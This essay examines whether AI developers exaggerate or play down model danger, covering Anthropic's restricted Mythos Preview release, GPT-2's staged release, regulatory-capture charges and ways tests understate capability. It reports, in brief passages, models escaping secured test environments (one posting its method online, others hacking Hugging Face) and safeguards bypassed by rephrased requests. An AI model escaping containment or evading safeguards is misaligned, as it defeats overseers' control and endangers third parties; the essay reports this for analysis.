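Willison wrote that saying "our model is too dangerous to release" is a "great way to build ...", although he thought the caution was justified in this case. In the announcement, Anthropic told customers and investors that it had a model far ahead of its others. Nolan (2026) noted in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that this unusual stance could benefit Anthropic, which was then valued at about $380 billion and preparing to sell shares.

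Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by the time Fable 5 was released, according to Sureka's *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*. Mythos shouldn't get credit for the whole increase. A private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money, so the April figure was probably already out of date. Annualised revenue had also reached $47 billion by May, and nobody has separated the effect of the announcement from that of sales.

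Withholding the model may also have helped Anthropic politically. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the two were fighting in court. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 17 April. A source close to the negotiations told Axios that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without the new model's abilities. A public release would also have shown officials those abilities, but under the restricted release they needed Anthropic's permission to use them.

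But Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales by holding the model back. It provided up to $100 million of free usage, which would have cost the company less than that in computing, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Amodei, answering a critic, said the company probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has given no figures, but a company that keeps its best product off the market would naturally lose some of its lead. The publicity also led to accusations that Anthropic was marketing through fear.

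### Which explanation fits best?

The table compares what happened with what one would expect if each motive were the only one. "Compatible" means the observation does little to support or weaken the explanation.

| Observation | Danger | Cost | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft said the model had to become more efficient before general release | Unexpected | Expected | Unexpected |
| Organisations that maintain critical software got access, with free usage | Expected | Unexpected | Compatible |
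| Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model | Expected | Unexpected | Compatible |
| Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after saying its safeguards weren't ready | Unexpected | Compatible | Compatible |
| Anthropic found more computing capacity before the release | Compatible | Expected | Compatible |
| Anthropic announced a model that the public couldn't use | Compatible | Compatible | Expected |

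The model's danger best explains who got access to it and what Fable 5 refuses to do. If cost had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would have had no reason to block hacking requests, which are a small part of what customers want. But danger doesn't explain the sentence about efficiency in the leaked draft. Anthropic probably needed both better safeguards and cheaper or more plentiful computing before a general release, and whichever came last would have determined the date. Its statement that safety was the only motive is therefore hard to accept in full.

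The case that publicity was a main motive is weaker, because everything on record can be explained without it. The leak had already revealed the model, and Anthropic could hardly have recruited some 50 organisations in secret. The company clearly benefited from the attention, but most companies would announce a model this capable whatever they planned to do with it.

If the model had been harmless but just as expensive, Anthropic would probably have sold it in April to anyone who would pay enough. The company would probably still have released it to defenders first if it had been cheap but just as dangerous. Both are guesses, and evidence from the company's internal discussions could prove them wrong.

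### Did the delay help defenders?

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Large companies could fix their own code, and some did so quickly. A new release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

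Open-source software was harder to patch because volunteers maintain much of it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives a lower rate of 6% (97 patches for 1,596 reported findings), probably because its total includes less serious flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

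These counts were made early, since Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and it admits that it probably missed some patches. But the delay was shorter than those 90 days. Fable 5 came out almost four weeks before 6 July, when the period ended for flaws reported on the day of the announcement.

A patch also protects people only after they install it. Until then, it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. So the number of flaws found is a poor measure of whether the delay worked. That depends on whether defenders had protection in place before attackers could get a similar model.

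### How likely is a useful head start?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a developer that gives its AI model first to selected defenders and later to everyone. The head start works only if the defenders deploy their protection before the general release and before attackers get a substitute. Attackers might get one by stealing or distilling the AI model, building their own, or waiting for another company to publish one.

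Commey assumes that each side has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, given that it hasn't succeeded yet. The chance that the head start works is then:

*μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))*

μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, τ is the head start in years, and e is about 2.718. The first part, μ ÷ (μ + λ), is the chance that defenders finish before attackers with no time limit. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the general release.

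The 63 days between Mythos Preview's announcement and Fable 5 are about 0.173 years. Commey's baseline attacker rate is 0.95 a year, so attackers take just over a year on average. If defenders have a rate of 4 a year, an average of three months, the first part of the formula is 4 ÷ 4.95, or 0.81, and the second is 0.57. Multiplying them gives about 46%.

Nobody has measured either rate. Commey calls the baseline values illustrative, and 4 a year is the fastest defender rate in the main calculations. The table shows how much the answer depends on the defender rate, with the attacker rate kept at 0.95.

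| Average time to deploy protection | 63-day head start | 180-day head start | No general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (rate of 4) | 46% | 74% | 81% |
| About 5 months (rate of 2.5) | 33% | 59% | 72% |
| 12 months (rate of 1) | 15% | 32% | 51% |

With a head start this short, how quickly attackers find a substitute makes little difference. Even if they never found one, the 46% would rise only to 50%, because half of the defenders would still need more than 63 days to patch. A longer delay or faster patching would have helped much more.

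The patching figures roughly indicate the real defender rate. If Anthropic had reported all 530 serious flaws on 7 April, patching 14% of them in 45 days would imply a rate of about 1.2 a year, and the head start would succeed only 18% of the time. The true patching rate was probably higher, since many reports were newer and some patches went uncounted, but users still had to install the patches. Large companies repairing their own products may have been much faster than either rate.

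The calculation also treats the general release as the date attackers get the model. That would be right for an open-weight release, the kind Commey studies, but Fable 5 stayed on Anthropic's servers with its hacking abilities restricted. Defenders had longer than 63 days if the safeguards held, but the safeguards may not have held for long. White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around them, and he gave this as the reason for the June export-control order. Fortune reported his account within a week of the launch.

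In October, about six months after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, the open-weight Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The arrival of this substitute ended the head start for defenders who had still not protected their systems. With an attacker rate of 0.95 a year, the chance of a substitute within six months is about 38%, so its arrival doesn't show that the rate is wrong.

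### Who has to wait?

Holding a model back delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey's baseline assumes that skilled attackers find a substitute in about 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. At those rates, a restriction delays defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview after the June expansion, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools.

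This isn't enough to show that Anthropic should have released the model sooner. Less skilled attackers have the fewest alternatives, so a general release without safeguards would help them most. Commey compared permanent restriction, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with almost no safeguards across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best for society in some combinations. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44%, the defenders' head start in 31% and permanent restriction in 18%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions and aren't probabilities that a policy is right.

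What is best for society may also differ from what is best for the company. Commey describes a company's interest as:

*profit − the company's share of the harm × total harm*

In a hypothetical example, restricted access earns a developer 3 units more than a wide release would, but does 10 units of harm to defenders without access because they can't protect themselves. If the developer bears a fifth of that harm, it gains 3 and loses 2, so it restricts access even though society as a whole loses 7.

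Restricting a model can be profitable because it keeps customers dependent on the developer and protects its subscription revenue. The developer receives these benefits even if defenders never use the extra time it gives them. A company may also err in the opposite direction, by publishing open weights to weaken a rival's product while other people suffer from the misuse. So a company's decision to restrict a model is poor evidence that the restriction is good for society, even when the danger is real.

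### "The Oracle's Gambit"

A second model, in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), more strongly supports giving defenders early access. In it, a laboratory can release an AI model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both defenders and attackers. A defender and an attacker then race, in one-week rounds, to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch once it ships, and build an exploit.

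Early access helps because of the difference in the number of steps. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both, but the attacker still tends to finish first. If both have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to build an exploit independently, while the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If only the defender has it and the attacker still uses Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly 12 weeks, so the patch usually comes first.

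Landolt and colleagues calculated the laboratory's best choice for four successive improvements in AI models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, using 150 random draws of the two sides' abilities for each. Giving defenders early access was best in 80–95% of draws, reaching 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. For that step, the median head start was 12 weeks when the two sides competed over one flaw, and 80% of the results fell between 9 and 15 weeks. The actual head start was 63 days, or 9 weeks, at the bottom of this range. With two flaws, the main calculation gives 24 weeks.

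The inputs behind these percentages are much less reliable than they may appear. No one has measured how often a given model succeeds at each step in a real week of work. Instead, the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate weekly success rates from benchmark results and the models' system cards. For writing an exploit, it gave Mythos Preview a 26% chance each week, compared with 14% for Opus 4.6. The random draws reflect how much the five simulated experts disagreed. Since one model played all of them, they may share the same mistakes, and the true uncertainty could be much larger.

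The model also assumes that an attacker stays one generation behind until the laboratory releases its AI system, however long that takes, and that no rival company publishes a substitute. GLM-5.3 shows why these assumptions matter for a head start of several months.

The laboratory in this model also cares far more about defenders than a real company might. It counts the defenders' entire loss as its own, where Commey's company counts only a share. Its cost for each week of delay is a twentieth of the damage that one fully exposed exploit does in a week. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for that cost, so they tried a range of values and picked one at which a limited delay was best. For the Mythos step, early access was best at every value they tried, but the head start shortened as delay became more expensive. A company that loses more from waiting, or bears less of the harm, would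 therefore release the model to everyone sooner than the paper recommends.

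## Why might a developer overstate how dangerous its model is?

Most companies play down the dangers of their products, but an AI developer may exaggerate them, because the abilities that make a model dangerous often make it valuable as well. A model that can break into a bank's computers can also find the flaws the bank needs to fix. Looking dangerous can also make customers nervous and lead to stricter regulation, but some developers may gain more than they lose.

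### What a developer can gain

Warning that a model is dangerous can advertise its power to customers and investors. Customers discount a company's praise for its own product, but they may believe the same claim when the company gives it as a reason not to sell. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investment. Their reasoning is that a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot".

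If advertising is the motive, warnings should come shortly before launches and funding rounds, and they should mostly concern abilities that customers want, such as hacking skill, rather than disobedience. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview's system card says that an early version escaped from a secured test environment and posted details of its method on public websites. Few customers would pay for that, so advertising is a poor explanation for Anthropic's disclosure.

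Warnings can also attract staff who want to work on important problems, and officials who want access or advice. Evidence of this would have to come from recruits who say a warning drew them in, or from company records showing that recruiters and lobbyists helped plan one. A job advert at the end of a warning is weaker evidence, since companies add job adverts to all kinds of announcements.

Overstating a model's danger may frighten a government into passing rules that a large developer can afford to follow and a small one can't. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed for heavy burdens on competitors, including those that publish open weights. The best evidence of this motive is the text of a proposed rule, which shows who would have to comply and who would be exempt. It also matters whether the developer lobbied for or against the exemptions.

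A developer may also overstate danger to hide a less flattering reason for a delay. A company that is short of chips or disappointed with its model looks weak if it says so, but responsible if it cites safety. Signs of this would include internal records showing that the other problem came first, or a release as soon as that problem is solved, without new safeguards. A safety reason can also be true but incomplete, since danger and cost probably both held back Mythos Preview.

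Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about a policy's merits. This is sensible, because a company can profit from a true warning.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of writing coherently for a page or more. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, training code and training data, which came from 8 million web pages.

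In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It also reported that only about half of the samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers could reproduce the model. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people now attribute to OpenAI.

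The press coverage was less restrained. OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model beforehand, and one headline read "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions of the model and study the effects of each before deciding on the next, while partners in AI and security tested the biggest versions privately. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the four versions.

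| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The largest version of GPT-2 scored only 0.19 points more than the previous one, which made OpenAI more willing to publish it. Other groups were also catching up. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

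OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no cases of either. It did have evidence that misuse was possible, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

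Nine quiet months don't show that the warning was wrong, because the full model wasn't public for most of that time and machine-written spam is hard to recognise. The delay might have prevented some harm, although a determined group could evidently have built its own copy.

OpenAI was right that people would misuse language models, but the misuse came later than it expected and partly in different forms. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

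### How people judged the episode

Some critics at the time suspected a publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) describes the theory that OpenAI withheld the model because it knew a story about dangerous AI would get more coverage. EFF, a digital rights organisation, complained more specifically that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment, and had let journalists use the full model while academics, who could have checked the claims, had no access.

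EFF also objected to the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. A security researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake news in the same way, and OpenAI had given no date for publishing the model.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, arguing that researchers must consider how people might misuse a model before releasing it. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release might set a useful precedent but otherwise did little good, because others could easily replicate GPT-2. Four years later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some researchers still recommended staged release.

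Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but have little chance of predicting when. By 2024, anyone could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $20. *GPT2 five years on* quotes Clark as still confident in one proposal from the original announcement, that governments should monitor AI's abilities and effects.

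Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, is much harsher. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written after Anthropic released Fable 5, he accuses Anthropic of having "played the media like a fiddle" by warning about a model and then selling it with some guardrails added. Marcus points out that Clark and Dario and Daniela Amodei, all now at Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

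The overlap in authors is equally good evidence for the opposite view. These people had no product to sell in 2019, because OpenAI didn't offer access to its models until June 2020. If they gave the same kind of warning with and without a product, they may simply believe it. But they could still have gained in other ways, since OpenAI was looking for investors in 2019 and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

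### "Incredible marketing"

In April 2026, Sam Altman, whose own company had withheld GPT-2, accused Anthropic of using fear to market its model. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the restriction of Mythos Preview "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people that a bomb is about to fall on them and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million".

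Altman's comparison partly fits, because Anthropic had both announced the danger and controlled access to the best defence. But the $100 million was free usage for Anthropic's partners, not a price they paid. Altman also runs Anthropic's main rival. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* asked who had made the debate so heated in the first place (the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic). By August, OpenAI was giving a similar warning about its own work. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that OpenAI had found that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its safety framework.

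Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticises developers for making unsubstantiated claims. Her objection applies even if a developer sincerely believes its model is dangerous but doesn't publish what outsiders need to check its claims, such as the model's false-alarm rate and an older model's results on the same task.

Defenders also point to money that companies have given up. For example, Amodei (2025) writes in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control cost it significant short-term revenue. The sacrifice suggests that Anthropic takes some risks seriously, but it isn't evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

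Events in 2026 supported some of the warnings. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have had little reason to make these pauses. The incident shows that models can cause harm outside their developer's control, but also that the developer's precautions were poor.

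### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules that should protect the public end up protecting established companies. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He argues that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open-weight models.

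The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares overstating a model's danger to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generic drugs can't enter the market. Regulation would most plausibly shut out developers of open-weight models. If a law required developers to monitor their users and withdraw a model when something went wrong, Anthropic could comply, but a developer that had published its weights could not.

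Amodei replies that Anthropic supports rules that spare small companies. California's SB 53, a transparency and whistleblower protection law for AI companies, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption and that start-ups are among its most important customers. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, so the amendments helped large developers too.

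Other companies' behaviour is better evidence. If SB 53 had protected large developers from small ones, most large developers would presumably have wanted it. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it openly. The Decoder also cites reports that OpenAI tried to pressure the law's supporters with legal threats.

Sacks has since made a narrower accusation that is easier to check. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports on a draft federal bill that Sacks says Anthropic wrote. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier model, which is about a tenth of the calculations in a recent frontier run. If a dollar keeps buying 49% more chip performance each year, the cost of a run that size will fall tenfold in about six years, and many smaller companies will be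 able to afford one. Sacks's objection to a fixed limit is therefore reasonable, though legislators could solve the problem by raising the limit over time or adding a revenue exemption like California's.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed every frontier developer equally would help the leader stay ahead, even if it exempted small firms. But companies behind Anthropic have asked for limits too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes pleas from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on a single day. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) suggests that they may want to block new competitors, which would benefit all three.

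Sacks would rather see developers slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approvals. A large company would find it harder to use liability against small rivals, because liability depends on the harm a product does and not on paperwork. But small companies are less able to survive a large lawsuit.

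### How to test a claim of danger

A developer can exaggerate without lying. In a Cornell study of GPT-2, 72% of one group of readers found a news article by the model credible, compared with 83% for articles from the *New York Times*. A developer that reported only the first figure would be telling the truth but omitting that readers found real articles credible only slightly more often. The claim would be false if the developer had invented the survey or misreported the result. If the claim is true and complete, the fact that it also helps sales is no reason to doubt it.

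The 83% is a base rate, which is how often something happens without the model. Readers need a base rate to judge almost any claim of danger. If a model finds 50 flaws in a program, that means little unless readers know how many flaws people and ordinary tools were already finding.

Comparing a model with an older or cheaper one shows whether the danger is new. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI withheld longest produced text barely more convincing than that of a version it had already published. By November 2019, withholding it offered little protection, however dangerous machine-written text might be in general.

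Independent replication can expose false claims, but only if the outsiders repeat the same task. Success at an easier version or failure at a harder one is weak evidence about the original claim. The outsiders may also have a commercial interest in the result.

Readers can judge how much to trust a developer's next warning by how accurate its past ones were, provided someone wrote down in advance what would count as accurate. There are too few clear cases to calculate a reliable accuracy rate. OpenAI's GPT-2 warning was at best partly accurate. Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread was more accurate. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. His forecast proved roughly right in October, with GLM-5.3.

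Warnings are also hard to judge because a good one may prevent the harm it predicts. If defenders fix their software in time, the attack never happens and the warning looks like a false alarm.

### Could small models do what Mythos Preview did?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and had written a working exploit for it without human help. An attacker could use the flaw to take complete control of a machine that shares files over a network. Anthropic also reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Outsiders soon tried to reproduce both results with other models.

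The best-known attempt, described in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, used small open-weight models. Fort's company, AISLE, gave eight cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with some background, and all eight found it. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another came close, even though the prompt had hinted at the kind of arithmetic error involved.

After a reader raised the question, AISLE tested whether six of the models could recognize that the FreeBSD flaw had been repaired. It ran each model three times on the old code and three times on the repaired code. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. One model made no mistakes, and three reported a flaw in the repaired code every time.

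False alarms matter because most code has no serious flaw. The share of alarms that are real is:

*b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)*

Here b is the share of functions that contain a flaw, s is the chance of detecting a flaw, and f is the chance of a false alarm on sound code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them are flawed. A model that finds every flaw but raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the sound functions would report 10 real flaws and 6,660 false ones. For half of its alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Ordinary code may cause fewer false alarms than newly repaired functions, but the test gives no reason to expect a rate that low, since even the model that made no mistakes had only three chances to make one.

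Semgrep, another security company, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, reports that Semgrep gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE later used cheap models, along with software that first narrowed the search, to find the FreeBSD flaw again, but it didn't claim to have found the OpenBSD one.

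AISLE did not test whether the small models could build a working exploit, but the models reasoned well about how an attack might work. When AISLE told them that the attack code was too long to fit in the available space, several suggested ways around the problem, but none suggested Mythos Preview's solution, which was to split the code across 15 requests.

Comparisons with stronger models support Anthropic on this point. ExploitBench, which tests how far models can turn known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, found that Mythos Preview achieved a complete takeover on 16 to 18 of 41 bugs, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. XBOW, a company that automates security testing, also found Mythos Preview substantially better at identifying possible flaws in source code. Both noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run, and XBOW thought it was probably the better choice for most purposes.

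Mythos Preview's results on real software varied by program. Mozilla used its help to fix 271 flaws in Firefox. These made up most of Mozilla's security fixes in April 2026 and exceeded its total for the previous 15 months. But in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw, while earlier AI tools had found a dozen or more. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Curl is a hard test, though, because other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly and it is much simpler than a browser.

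Most of those who judged Mythos had an interest in the result. AISLE sells a rival system for finding flaws, and one of its advisers is Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert who cited AISLE's experiment when he called Mythos hype. Semgrep and XBOW also sell security products. The results are still useful because all three companies published enough detail for others to see how the tasks differed.

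Outside measurements support Anthropic's central claim that Mythos Preview could write exploits that earlier models almost never managed. But the announcement didn't explain how hard the flaws were to find. Anthropic's own security team called the FreeBSD flaw "relatively straightforward", and small models recognised it once someone showed them where to look. Describing it as "17 years old" makes it sound almost impossible to spot, but a flaw can survive that long simply because nobody examined the code carefully.

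## Why might a developer understate how dangerous its model is?

A developer that says its model is dangerous may have to delay the release, pay for safeguards and answer to the government. This gives it a reason to understate the danger, even though calling the model dangerous may also attract customers and investors. The temptation is greatest when a test result is close to a capability threshold, because a small change in how the developer runs or describes the test can then determine whether stronger safeguards apply.

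### What it costs to admit danger

Most obviously, acknowledging a danger can delay a model's release. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. By the earlier estimate, a 60-day delay could cost OpenAI a little over $2 billion in gross profit. Safeguards can also make the product worse, since they block some honest requests along with the dangerous ones.

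A developer that discloses its model's dangers may also lose customers. A bank that reads that a model sometimes ignores instructions might refuse to use it in payment systems, even if rival models behave just as badly and their developers haven't said so.

If a model does harm, lawyers can use the developer's own warnings to argue that it knew the risk and released the model anyway. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". But investors can also sue a company for hiding a danger it knew about.

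In a hypothetical case, a developer that cares only about money must decide how to report a borderline test result. Admitting that the result is above the threshold would cost it $300 million in delay and safeguards. Calling the result safe would cost it $1 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost trust, but only if someone found out. Honesty would be the less expensive choice if the chance of discovery were above 30%. That chance may be much lower for a test that only the developer's staff can see.

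### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model under export controls. Anthropic took both offline, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

The trigger seems to have come from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to reveal software flaws just by rephrasing their question, then took the finding to the White House. Some reports suggest the researchers told Anthropic first. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells rival models, so analysts disagreed about whether it acted out of alarm or for competitive reasons.

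Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal them without any trick. Dozens of security executives supported Anthropic in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, calling the ability normal for any model built to write secure code. One of them, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, said no useful model can fully stop people from getting around its safeguards. The usual response is to tell the company and let it fix the problem. Wysopal also complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government judged the danger.

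Three weeks before the order, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. It then argued that a hole in its own safeguards hardly mattered. Both statements could be true, because the particular flaws may have been easy to find with other tools. But with its best products offline, Anthropic had a strong reason to call the problem small. The executives' letter is somewhat better evidence, although many security companies use these models and wanted them back.

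Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days. Nobody has published what the shutdown cost. The company's annualised revenue in May was $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If a tenth of that revenue had depended on the two models and disappeared, Anthropic would have lost about $245 million over the 19 days. The real loss could have been much smaller, since customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, or larger if they moved to a rival and stayed.

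OpenAI was also affected, initially limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, had told Roytburg in June that the order would have a "chilling effect". He thought OpenAI might hesitate before its next launch and foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries.

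These events don't clearly give developers a reason to stay silent about danger. By these accounts, the order against Anthropic came after an outsider found the problem, not because Anthropic published an alarming test result. A developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment could build stronger safeguards or give outsiders fewer chances to test its model. The request to OpenAI also suggests that officials may restrict a very capable model whatever its developer says about the danger. Still, an executive who watched a rival lose its two best products overnight would probably hesitate to volunteer a borderline result.

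### How to understate danger without lying

A developer can make a model look weaker by giving it too few attempts. If the model completes a dangerous task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

In this invented example, a model solves a task in 10% of attempts. It fails ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it solves the task at least once in about 65% of sets of ten attempts. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates.

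| Success on one attempt | At least once in 10 | At least once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A developer could truthfully report either 10% or 65%. The better figure depends on how easily a user can recognise a success. Someone writing an exploit can run each version to see whether it works, so extra attempts take little effort. Someone following instructions for growing a virus might need weeks in a laboratory to find out which version was right. The 65% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that lacks one essential fact may fail every time.

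Giving the model too few attempts is one form of weak elicitation. Testers can also leave out a tool that a real attacker would have, stop the model early, or mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. All of these lower the score without making the published number false.

A missing human baseline can have the same effect. Suppose a model answers 45% of a set of virology questions correctly, and specialists answer 25%. The model's score looks poor if readers don't see the specialists' score.

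Vague thresholds make the score almost irrelevant. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon, but never says which result would count, it is never obliged to act, whatever the result. A developer can also move the threshold. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the new wording on AI research acceptable. He is more worried about the biological threshold, because it now covers only AI that substitutes for scarce human experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon.

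Anthropic has also relied less on thresholds since February 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a move away from yes-or-no thresholds and towards overall assessments of risk. This is partly reasonable, since one test can't capture everything that makes a model dangerous. But outsiders can check a score against a fixed limit much more easily than they can check an overall judgement.

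Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a threshold as crossed if the danger is obvious, even if the model hasn't crossed it. That might lead to sensible decisions, but outsiders can infer little from a developer's promise about how the developer will act in a borderline case.

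If a system card appears weeks after the model, its results come too late to affect the launch, and customers already depend on the product. Even a report published on time can be out of date. Anthropic's report of 14 August covered its models only up to 15 July, which Mowshowitz considers a long gap at the current pace.

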